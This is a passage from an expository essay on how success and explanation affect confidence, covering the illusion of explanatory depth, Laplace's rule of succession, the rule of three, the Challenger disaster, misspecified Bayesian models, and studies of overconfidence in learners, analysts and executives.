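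Zeveney and Marsh found no drop after people had listed characteristics. This may be because listing what they know encourages people, or because the groups of 50 were too small to detect an effect as slight as the one from copying.

People might also interpret the question differently in the two ratings. They may first take "understand" to mean knowing how to use a device, and realise only when they have to explain it that the researchers meant the mechanism, a possibility Silk-Eglit and Kurtz considered. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told participants before the first rating to consider how well they could explain the chain of causes. The ratings still fell, so misreading is unlikely to fully explain the drop, though participants may not have absorbed the instruction until they had to write their explanations.

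The third experiment, with 264 people, mixed devices with natural events and political questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. Again, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood very different things. But 145 people finished the copying task and only 119 finished the explaining task, which suggests that more people gave up when they had to explain. If those who gave up were less inclined to examine their own knowledge, their absence would make the effect look larger than it is. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in this experiment than in the second, even though more people dropped out of this one.

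The two research teams' results are compatible. Zeveney and Marsh showed that explaining lowers people's ratings of their own understanding more than listing does, but their participants explained every disorder they rated, so the experiment could not show whether explaining one disorder would also lower ratings of others. In his thesis, Meyers proposes that explaining something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while.

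To test this, he used ChatGPT to grade the quality of people's explanations. The more a person's first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, the more they tended to lower that rating, but only for the thing they had explained. We would expect this if people notice specific gaps in their understanding, but not if they just feel more ignorant in general.

The first effect applies only to the item people explain, and it can raise their rating for that item if they explain it better than they expected. So the two effects together need not lower ratings for the explained item more than the second effect alone lowers ratings for the others, and Meyers and colleagues did not reliably find that they did. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings for everything else. The same happened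 with snow. Keen cyclists who took the bicycle test made few mistakes, and their average rating rose from 5.4 to 5.6.

Procedures are harder to fit into this model. When Meyers added common procedures to the mixture of topics, the illusion disappeared. Yet in an unpublished experiment from 2015, Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things even after explaining how to boil an egg. The experiment had no control group that explained nothing, so participants may have lowered their ratings simply because they were answering for the second time.

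It is also unclear how long the lower ratings last. Meyers and colleagues expected the effect to be short-lived, but *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that part of the drop remained a week later.

### Does explaining a policy moderate people's opinions?

If people hold strong political opinions partly because they overestimate how well they understand the policies involved, showing them their mistake should make them more moderate. Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman tested this in 2013 by asking people to explain in detail how policies work. According to their summary, quoted in Kling's blog post *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding and moderated their opinions, while listing reasons for preferring a policy did neither.

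In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close, preregistered replications. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions were no less extreme. The replications therefore support the illusion but count against the idea that exposing it moderates political opinions. It can be reasonable for people to keep supporting a policy just as strongly after discovering that they do not understand it well. Someone may support a policy because she trusts the experts who recommend it, and that trust does not depend on her being able to explain it herself.

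In 2022, Sloman and Marc-Lluís Vives argued that explaining moderates opinions on issues that people judge by their consequences, but not on issues that involve protected values, which people refuse to trade for other benefits. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty because she thinks killing is always wrong has no reason to change her mind when she fails to explain how executions affect crime. The distinction is plausible, but close replications such as Crawford and Ruscio's reuse the original materials as far as possible, so it can explain their results only if their participants treated the policies as matters of principle and the earlier participants judged the same policies by their consequences.

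Trying to explain something may affect whom people listen to, even if it doesn't directly moderate their opinions. Meyers and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which people tried to explain an economic issue and then learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought about it. Participants moved further towards the economists' view than towards the public's. The same happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off, but not when they had explained nothing. However, Humiston (2023) reports in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* that exposing the illusion can also make people harder to persuade.

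### Search engines and chatbots

Looking up explanations online can make people more confident that they could explain things themselves. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had searched the internet for explanations felt better able to explain other things, which they had not looked up. The researchers interpreted this as people confusing knowledge they can find online with knowledge in their own heads.

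Eliseev (2023) found a simpler possible cause: people may mistake familiarity for understanding. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of search results, with short previews, before they read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched, possibly because the previews made the explanations feel familiar.

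Familiarity is a weaker explanation for why people in the 2015 experiments became more confident about topics they had not looked up. Previews may raise confidence about a particular explanation, while easy access to information may raise confidence more generally.

Chatbots could also make people overestimate how well they understand things. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside sources, including AI, become easier to use. It also says people may be misled when they mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. People can make this mistake with chatbots, because language models sometimes explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it.

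The two accounts of the search effect lead to different predictions about chatbots. A chatbot usually answers directly, without first showing a list of previews, so if previews cause the extra confidence, chatbots should produce less of it than search engines. If people confuse access with knowledge, chatbots should produce at least as much, because they can offer an explanation of almost anything. An experiment could give one group an explanation through a chatbot and another group the same text on a plain page. Both groups would then need to rate their understanding and write their own explanations without help, because one group's higher ratings are an illusion only if that group can't explain any better than the other.

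## How much does a run of success prove?

To judge whether a person or a machine has become too confident after succeeding, we need to know how much confidence the successes justify. Two simple formulas give an answer when nothing has gone wrong yet. Both rely on assumptions that are often wrong in practice, and when they are, the successes usually prove less than the formulas imply.

### Laplace's rule of succession

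The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), starts with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. Laplace asks how likely a third draw is to be white.

The urn must hold either two white balls or one of each colour. Two white balls would always give two white draws, while one of each would give them a quarter of the time. Laplace treats the two possibilities as equally likely at the start, so after two white draws their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The chance of a third white draw is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

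The rule of succession applies the same reasoning to an attempt whose chance of success, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that every value of p is equally likely at the start and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all values of p:

∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of the first n gives the probability that the next attempt will succeed after n successes and no failure:

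(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is 2/3 after one success and no failures, 11/12 after ten successes and 99% after 98. The chance that n successes will be followed by another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than half when n is large. Someone with 100 successes and no failures should be 99% sure of the next attempt but only about 50% sure of the next 100.

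Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. His formula is meant for someone who knows only the number of successes.

### The rule of three

A surgeon who has never had a particular complication may want to know how common it could still be. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no complications in n independent operations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

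(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who report no deaths or complications, if n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without cutting a bile duct could still have a true rate of about 6%.

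The 95% limit means that any rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. But if every rate is equally likely at the start, as in Laplace's rule, the rate has a 95% chance of being below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same limit.

### Twenty-four Space Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

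By Laplace's rule, 24 successes leave a 1 in 26 chance of failure on the next flight, or about 4%. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives 2%. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 12%. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure, or more than 800 years of daily flights.

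Later estimates of the risk fell between the managers' figure and the upper limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a study for NASA just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. A much later NASA analysis, described in a collectSPACE news report, put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. If this later analysis is right, NASA was lucky to complete 24 safe flights, since the chance of doing so was only about 7%.

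Feynman also argued that the flights had gone less well than the count of safe returns suggested. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid-fuel rockets. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them, and officials took those flights' safe return as evidence that it was safe to fly again. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman replied that the design did not allow for any erosion. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from the first safe shot in Russian roulette. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people interpret such near misses.

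The number of successes also depends on what people count as a failure. The US aviation regulator treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In tests, about two-thirds of the sets of Shuttle engine blades that had run beyond a certain time had cracks. Under a looser definition that counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, no engine had failed.

Feynman thought the record of other rockets was a better guide. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He guessed that mature designs failed about 1 time in 50, and that great care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and they preferred engineering judgment to statistics. "Statistics don't count for anything," NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*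 (1989). The officials justified their preference by the historical success of crewed flights. Feynman considered this inconsistent, since they were relying on one historical record after rejecting another.

### Rival explanations

A success supports one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. The strength of this support is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the success if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. By Bayes's rule, the odds after the success are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

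| Chance of losing the Shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5% |

The 24 safe flights were strong evidence against a loss rate of 1 in 5, but they barely helped distinguish the managers' figure from the engineers' figure. They were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure (0.9998/0.786), so someone who had considered the two figures equally likely should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. A loss is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure, so Challenger's last flight counted far more heavily against the managers' figure than all the earlier flights had counted for it.

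Repeated success does not favour a hypothesis if a rival predicts it equally well. Ten independent successes that are each twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other give a combined likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if each is equally likely under both, the ratio stays at 1. The man with the brain tumour improved on steroids, as he might have done if he had vasculitis, so a longer improvement of the same kind would have added little evidence for vasculitis.

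Successes count for more when a mistake would probably have caused a failure. Feynman praised the Shuttle's software testing, in which a separate group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested the software as a customer would. The group found unexpected errors only about six times in all the years of programming. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, on the grounds that they were unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Yet passing tests like these is better evidence than completing the same number of flights on which a fault might have gone unnoticed. People who test only cases where their own hypothesis predicts success lose much of this advantage.

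### Changed conditions

Both formulas assume that the chance of success stays the same. Laplace observed that if people use a different coin for every throw, the past throws are no guide to the next one. The best-known illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a farmer feeds a chicken every day until the day he kills it. After 100 feedings, Laplace's rule gives the chicken a 99% chance of another meal, and its confidence would be highest on the morning it dies. The feedings also have a likelihood ratio near 1, since a farmer feeds a chicken just as reliably whether he wants to eat it or keep it.

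Challenger took off in colder weather than any earlier Shuttle launch. If launches that cold count as a separate kind of attempt, the record contained no successes. With n = 0, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of failure and the rule of three gives no upper limit. That estimate is too pessimistic, because engineers knew a good deal about rockets and rubber, but they could not simply apply the record of warmer launches to this one. NASA also planned to run the engines, which had mostly flown at 104% of their rated power, at 109% on later flights. Engineers expected cracks to form in about half the time at that level.

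Conditions can also improve. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 came in the first half of that time, and engineers had apparently fixed many of the causes. An average over the whole period would overstate the current risk from those faults. For the same reason, a new rocket is most dangerous when it has flown least. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than predicted by risk models, which typically describe a mature vehicle after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early faults.

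### Survivorship

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. An audience that hears only from that winner will see an impressive record and no failures. Concluding that the winner can predict coin tosses would be an example of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from visible successes while overlooking unseen failures.

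If a researcher had picked one person in advance, ten correct predictions would be 1,024 times more likely from someone who could always predict the coin than from someone who was guessing. But finding exactly one perfect record among all 1,024 people is no evidence that anyone in the group had a special ability, because that result is equally likely with or without such a person. If everyone is guessing, the chance that exactly one person gets all ten right is about 37%. If one person can always predict the coin, the chance that the other 1,023 each make at least one mistake is also about 37%.

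Laplace wrote that steady good fortune is proof of competence and a reason to favor fortunate people when hiring. This is sound advice if the employer knows how many others tried the same thing and how they did. An investor's ten good years are weaker evidence of skill if thousands of people were investing and only the successful ones remain to apply for the job.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

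A person using Bayes's rule divides 100% of their belief among the hypotheses they have considered. If all of these are false, the probabilities still add up to 100%, and more evidence can make one of the false hypotheses seem almost certain. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Laplace's rule is misspecified in the chicken's case because it assumes that the chance of being fed, though unknown, is constant, whereas the farmer changes his behaviour.

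*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, such a learner's belief becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as evidence accumulates. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct; otherwise it contains the least bad of the wrong hypotheses, and there may be more than one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that belief also gathers around the least bad hypotheses in much larger families of models.

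"Least bad" has an exact meaning here. For each observation, take the probability that the truth gives it, divide by the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and take the logarithm. The average of this logarithm over many observations is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for the truth and larger for worse hypotheses. For a fair coin and the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability q, it is

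D(q) = ½ ln(0.5/q) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − q)).

Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 42% or 60% of the time. The fair coin's divergences from these hypotheses are 0.0130 and 0.0204, so each toss adds 0.0074 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of 42%. After 10,000 tosses, the odds are typically about 10³² to 1, and the learner is practically certain that a fair coin favours tails.

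A learner can become nearly certain of one hypothesis even when it is no better than the others. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered a fair coin and a learner who thinks that it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. These hypotheses are equally wrong. If the learner initially considers them equally likely, the odds in favour of 60% are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, so 12 more heads than tails makes the learner over 99% sure of 60%. A difference of about 30 in either direction is not unusual in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

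| Number of tosses | How often the learner ends up over 99% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Half of these learners are sure that the coin favours heads, and the other half are sure that it favours tails. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair solves the problem. If 516 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the odds favour a 60% chance of heads over a 40% chance by about 430,000 to 1, but they favour a fair coin over a 60% chance of heads by about 1.1 million to 1.

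When one hypothesis is slightly less wrong than the other, the learner eventually settles on it, but may first become certain of the worse one. Yang and Zhu calculated that if a learner must choose between a 42% and a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin, 1,000 tosses leave it over 99% sure of 60% in about 15% of cases. This can happen when the hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. If the choices are 40% and 42%, the learner settles on 42% without first becoming certain of 40%.

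Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists so often find nearly 100% support for an evolutionary tree, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. All such analyses use simplified models of how DNA changes. In one of their simulations, the candidates included the true tree, but the model of DNA change was wrong. With DNA sequences of 10,000 positions, the method gave a false tree more than 99% support in about 17% of the simulated datasets. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich and colleagues, 2020) documented similar overconfidence in economics and neuroscience research.

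Sometimes the learner does not even settle on the least bad hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated a learner that fitted straight-line relationships to data and wrongly assumed that the random noise was equally strong everywhere. As the data grew, its belief moved to worse and worse models. An artificial agent that considers only wrong hypotheses about its surroundings faces the same dangers.

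Setting aside some probability for "something else" helps only a little. An unspecified hypothesis assigns no probability to each observation, so the learner cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for it. It is better to compare the favoured hypothesis with the data directly. A learner who is certain that a coin lands heads 42% of the time should expect about 4,200 heads in 10,000 tosses. A fair coin would give about 5,000, which is far too many to be chance if the true rate were 42%. Yang and Zhu note that biologists already use checks of this kind.

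### Ignoring success is also an error

A long run of success is evidence, and people can give it too little weight. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new dye for X-ray scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in 0.15% of patients. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times the old risk. But a doctor who rejected the new dye for this reason would be treating a lack of data as evidence of danger.

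Winkler and colleagues instead start from what doctors might reasonably believe before seeing any patients. They assume an average risk of 0.15%, as with the old dye, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the curve they fit to those two assumptions implies about a two-thirds chance, before any patient has received the dye, that the risk is below one in a million. But when they tried stronger and weaker starting beliefs with the same average, the 95% limit after 167 patients never rose above 0.4%.

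They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her. If this record had proved that the test never gives false alarms, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. Under the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, and with the disorder affecting 1 baby in 250,000, the chance that she had it was under 2%. Their estimate, which combined the record with expert advice about the test, was about 5%, so the supposedly cautious figure would have understated the danger to Casey by more than half.

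Challenger's engineers overlooked evidence from successful flights too. In a teleconference with NASA the night before the launch, the company that made the rockets presented an analysis of earlier O-ring damage that left out the flights without damage. Those flights had mostly taken place in warm weather, so including them would have made the link between cold and damage much easier to see. Teaching material from the University of Waterloo, based on an article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, uses the case to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

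## Does success make people more certain than the evidence allows?

Bayes's rule and the formulas derived from it show how much confidence a run of success justifies. Psychologists have compared this standard with what people believe after succeeding, using tasks in which the experimenter knows how much each success proves. In these experiments, success makes people more certain even when it proves nothing, though often only slightly more certain than the evidence justifies. Outside the laboratory, researchers have reported that stock analysts, chief executives and whole companies do worse after a good run. Overconfidence is one of several possible explanations for these results.

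### Learning a hidden rule

In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018) asked 552 people to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy". A hidden rule determined which objects were daxxy. It could be as simple as "red" or combine colour, size and shape. Each person saw 24 objects one at a time, said whether each was daxxy and learned whether the answer was right. After each object, they said whether they were certain what the word meant.

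The researchers compared these reports with the calculations of an ideal learner, a computer program that uses Bayes's theorem to update the probabilities of a very large set of possible rules. The program predicted people's accuracy reasonably well. It was worse at predicting their certainty, which depended mainly on their recent success. The best predictor, the share of their last five answers that were right, accounted for 58% of the variance in certainty.

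Recent accuracy is a sensible clue that a belief is right, but it can mislead. Suppose the rule is "red or small", and eight objects differ in colour (red or green), size and shape. Someone who thinks the rule is just "red" will be wrong only about the two small green objects. If she sees five of the eight, chosen at random, there is an 11% chance that neither of those two is among them. She would then get all five right and might feel certain of the wrong rule, although "red or small" fits those five equally well.

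People's certainty rose on some of the hardest rules even though their accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. Martí and colleagues suggest that this may be overconfidence. But people became highly certain only about the rules they had learned well.

The 58% applies to average certainty for each rule and trial, not to how well recent accuracy predicts a particular person's answer. By this measure, the ideal learner's uncertainty about which objects were daxxy predicted people's certainty even better than recent accuracy did. Recent accuracy was the better predictor once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between rules. In an analysis that combined several predictors, the ideal learner's uncertainty still helped to predict people's certainty, but less than recent accuracy or the total number of right answers.

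Recent accuracy also has an advantage in this comparison because it reflects how attentive each person was, while the ideal learner's values depend only on the objects shown. An attentive person will tend to get more answers right and have better reasons to be certain, so her accuracy and certainty can rise together even if she never thinks about her score.

Two further experiments tested whether the result depended on the question or the feedback. In one, 536 people said whether they were certain their latest answer was right, instead of whether they knew what the word meant. Recent accuracy, this time including the current answer, was again the best predictor. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 61% for the ideal learner's best value.

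In the other experiment, 577 people received no feedback. They saw all eight objects at once with the correct labels, said whether they were certain of the rule, and then labelled the objects themselves from memory. Their accuracy predicted their certainty better than the ideal learner did. Martí and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on their performance even without feedback. However, they stated their certainty before they labelled anything, so they could not have based it on their scores. A simpler reading is that people who had understood the rule knew they had.

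Yang, Martí and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning*, gave an easier version of the task to children aged four to eight and analysed answers from 71 of them. Each child judged 12 shapes and showed how sure they were by pointing to one of three pictures of a child. Recent accuracy predicted certainty much better than the ideal learner did among the older half, but the ideal learner predicted it slightly better among the younger half. The researchers concluded that children rely more on feedback as they grow up.

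The evidence for this change is weak. The researchers ranked the predictors by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower scores are better and differences of less than about 2 mean little. Among the older children, recent accuracy scored 450.7 and the ideal learner 480.2. Among the younger ones, the scores were 528.5 and 527.8, too close to favour either predictor. A second analysis favoured the ideal learner for the younger group, but that group had only 35 children.

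Adults who are new to a task may be especially prone to overconfidence. In 2018, Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning had people learn to diagnose fictional diseases from symptoms, with feedback after each case. The beginners were cautious at first, but after some practice their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning proposed that beginners build theories on a handful of cases and trust them too much. If so, a few early successes can make people more overconfident than they were with no experience.

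*Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (Martí, 2021) describes a later experiment in which Sanchez and Dunning asked people to guess which of two lakes a fisherman was fishing in. One lake had mostly grey fish and the other mostly orange. Some people were certain after one or two catches. If 60% of the fish in one lake were grey and 60% in the other were orange, two grey fish would justify only 69% confidence. These people had not yet succeeded at the task, so people can become certain too early without a run of success.

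### Calling coin tosses

When people learn a rule, their successes are at least some evidence that they understand it, but correctly calling a fair coin is no evidence of skill, so any confidence it produces is an error. In 1975, Ellen Langer and her colleague Roth had people predict coin tosses and secretly arranged for their successes to come mostly early or mostly late. People who did well early rated themselves as better at predicting the coin than people who did well late. The experiment was one of the first on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence an outcome that one cannot.

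Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) write in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* that experiments relying on this kind of deception have been hard to replicate. Many studies of the illusion of control were also too small to be reliable. Roberts and colleagues avoided both problems by using fair coins and more than 12,000 people across five experiments. Participants tossed a real coin in two of the experiments and a virtual one in the other three.

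Most participants called five coin tosses. About 3% got all five right and another 3% got all five wrong. Because chance decided who succeeded, the lucky participants were no more skilled or self-assured to begin with than the unlucky ones. Some participants called five more tosses before answering most of the questions. Everyone then predicted how many of another 20 tosses they would call correctly.

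The right forecast for the next 20 coin tosses is ten correct calls, whatever happened before. People expected their luck to continue rather than even out, as it would under the gambler's fallacy. Each additional success raised their forecast by between 0.67 and 1.20 tosses out of 20. But they gave their past results far less weight than the coin's known odds. If they had projected their success rate onto the next 20 tosses, each success would have added four tosses to the forecast after five calls, or two after ten.

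Three of the experiments also asked people to bet real rewards on how many of the next five tosses they would call correctly. These were the choices in the two experiments that paid in dollars:

| Minimum number of correct calls | Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25 | 100% | $0.25 |
| 1 | $0.50 | 97% | $0.48 |
| 2 | $1 | 81% | $0.81 |
| 3 | $2 | 50% | $1.00 |
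| 4 | $4 | 19% | $0.75 |
| 5 | $8 | 3% | $0.25 |

People who had called more tosses correctly chose riskier bets, but the effect was small. Each success moved the average choice 0.10 to 0.17 of a row down the table of bets, so someone with five successes would typically choose a bet less than one row below that of someone with none. In another experiment, people could play again for up to $6.25 or take $1 for certain, and their earlier results had no detectable effect on their choice.

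Knowing about probability protected people only to a limited extent. People who correctly answered all four questions on a short probability test still raised their forecasts by 0.51 to 0.62 for each success. In one experiment, participants wrote advice on how to predict coin tosses, and those who had been luckier were more confident that their advice would help someone else.

The lucky people were not very overconfident, though. Their average forecasts were often only slightly above ten, while the unlucky people's were further below it. Roberts and colleagues conclude that bad luck may affect expectations more than good luck. But they also found that forecasts rose in almost a straight line with the number of successes, so the asymmetry could also arise if every success had an equal effect and people were a little pessimistic about calling coin tosses overall. The experiments are stronger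 evidence that past results influence expectations than that success makes people very overconfident.

People who tossed a real coin made forecasts that followed their results, even though those with extreme results were no more likely to doubt that the coin was random. Forecasts also followed results with a virtual coin, but there people with extreme results were more likely to doubt that it was random, so they might have changed their forecasts because they suspected it was rigged.

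It is less clear that participants thought they had a talent for prediction. In the fifth experiment, some people tossed a virtual coin without making any predictions. The more heads they saw, the more heads they expected in the next 20 tosses, and this effect was about as large as the effect of successful calls on forecasts. Much of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be a general habit of expecting more of what one has just seen. But successful callers did tend to give skill more credit for their results, and success had a greater effect on people who switched between heads and tails than on those who always made the same call. People who switch can more easily imagine that their choices made the difference.

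### Forecasters and chief executives

Researchers cannot randomly assign career success, so they look for signs of overconfidence in the records of people who succeeded. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does past success lead analysts to become overconfident?*, studied analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters tended to make a next forecast that was less accurate and further from the typical forecast of other analysts. Hilary and Menzly explain this by self-attribution bias, in which people credit their successes to their own ability and blame their failures on circumstances.

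Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even if the analysts' confidence never changed. Suppose luck alone decides which analysts beat the median. One in 16 will do so four times in a row, but half of that group will fail the next time. Their record gets worse because they were chosen for their good luck. However, regression would only return them to the average. It would not make them worse than other analysts or move their forecasts away from the consensus.

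Short records can make a slump after success look worse than it is. If someone tosses a fair coin three times, there are six equally likely sequences in which at least one toss follows a head:

| Sequence | Share of heads among tosses that follow a head |
|---|---|
| HHH | 100% |
| HHT | 50% |
| HTH | 0% |
| HTT | 0% |
| THH | 100% |
| THT | 0% |

The average is 42%, even though every toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that this bias had distorted research on streaks in basketball. It could also affect studies that compare analysts with their own past records, unless the researchers correct for it. Hilary and Menzly report that their result held under different statistical methods and controls, which makes an artefact less likely but does not rule it out.

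Analysts may also make bold forecasts for reasons unrelated to overconfidence. An analyst with a good record has less to lose by being wrong, and a forecast that differs from everyone else's may attract attention or generate trading for her employer. Forecasts made for these reasons would also tend to be less accurate than the consensus, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors.

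Company managers who forecast their own firms' results may show a similar pattern. Research summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012) found that investors and analysts reacted less to managers' forecasts after a run of successful ones. When a manager's streak was one standard deviation longer, the share price reaction was weaker by about 40% of its typical strength. The researchers interpret this as the market recognising that these managers are overconfident and their forecasts less accurate. They caution that such managers do not necessarily perform worse than others.

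Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, studied the acquisitions that individual chief executives made over time. They measured how the buyer's share price changed when it announced each deal, which shows whether investors expected the deal to make the buyer more valuable. On average, a chief executive's first deal had no effect on the share price, while later deals lowered it. Executives were more likely to buy again if their earlier acquisitions had done well, but earlier success did not prevent the later losses.

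Billett and Qian conclude that success made these executives overconfident, because executives who had always been overconfident should have lost value on their first deals as well. According to a press release on Newswise, the researchers think such executives often believe they are acting in the shareholders' interests.

But an executive's later deals could be worse for reasons other than overconfidence. The executive may buy the most suitable company first and then have to choose among less suitable ones. Regression to the mean may also contribute, because executives whose first deal went well, partly by luck, are more likely to make another. Regression alone should not make the later deals lose value, though, unless the typical deal loses value.

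A company's share price can fall after it announces a deal that raises its value, if investors had expected a better one. An earlier version of the study, *Are Overconfident Managers Born or Made?*, found evidence that investors anticipate future deals from a buyer's history. Suppose they see a 50% chance that a company will make a deal that raises its value by 2%. Its share price should already be about 1% higher. If the company then announces a deal that adds only 0.5%, its share price will fall by about 0.5%.

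Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, also report that overconfident buyers get lower returns when they announce deals. But one of their two measures classed buyers as overconfident if they had already made several acquisitions. If repeat buyers do worse for any of the other reasons, this measure would make overconfidence look like the cause. Their second measure, based on insiders' dealings in the company's shares, avoids this problem.

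### Near misses

A near miss is a good outcome that depended on luck, so it is also a warning. One example is a Shuttle flight that returned safely with damaged O-rings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even if the calculated risk has not changed.

In one experiment, participants managed a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover would fail, but one group also read about near misses on earlier drives. That group was more willing to take the risk. Because the groups differed only in what they had read, neither regression to the mean nor differences in skill can explain the result.

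Some of the extra willingness may have been reasonable. If each drive really had a 40% chance of failure, three safe drives in a row would happen only 22% of the time, so someone who doubted the 40% figure would have grounds to lower it. The safe drives should have changed nothing for someone who accepted the figure. An experimenter would need to know how much participants trusted the stated risk to show how much of the effect is a mistake.

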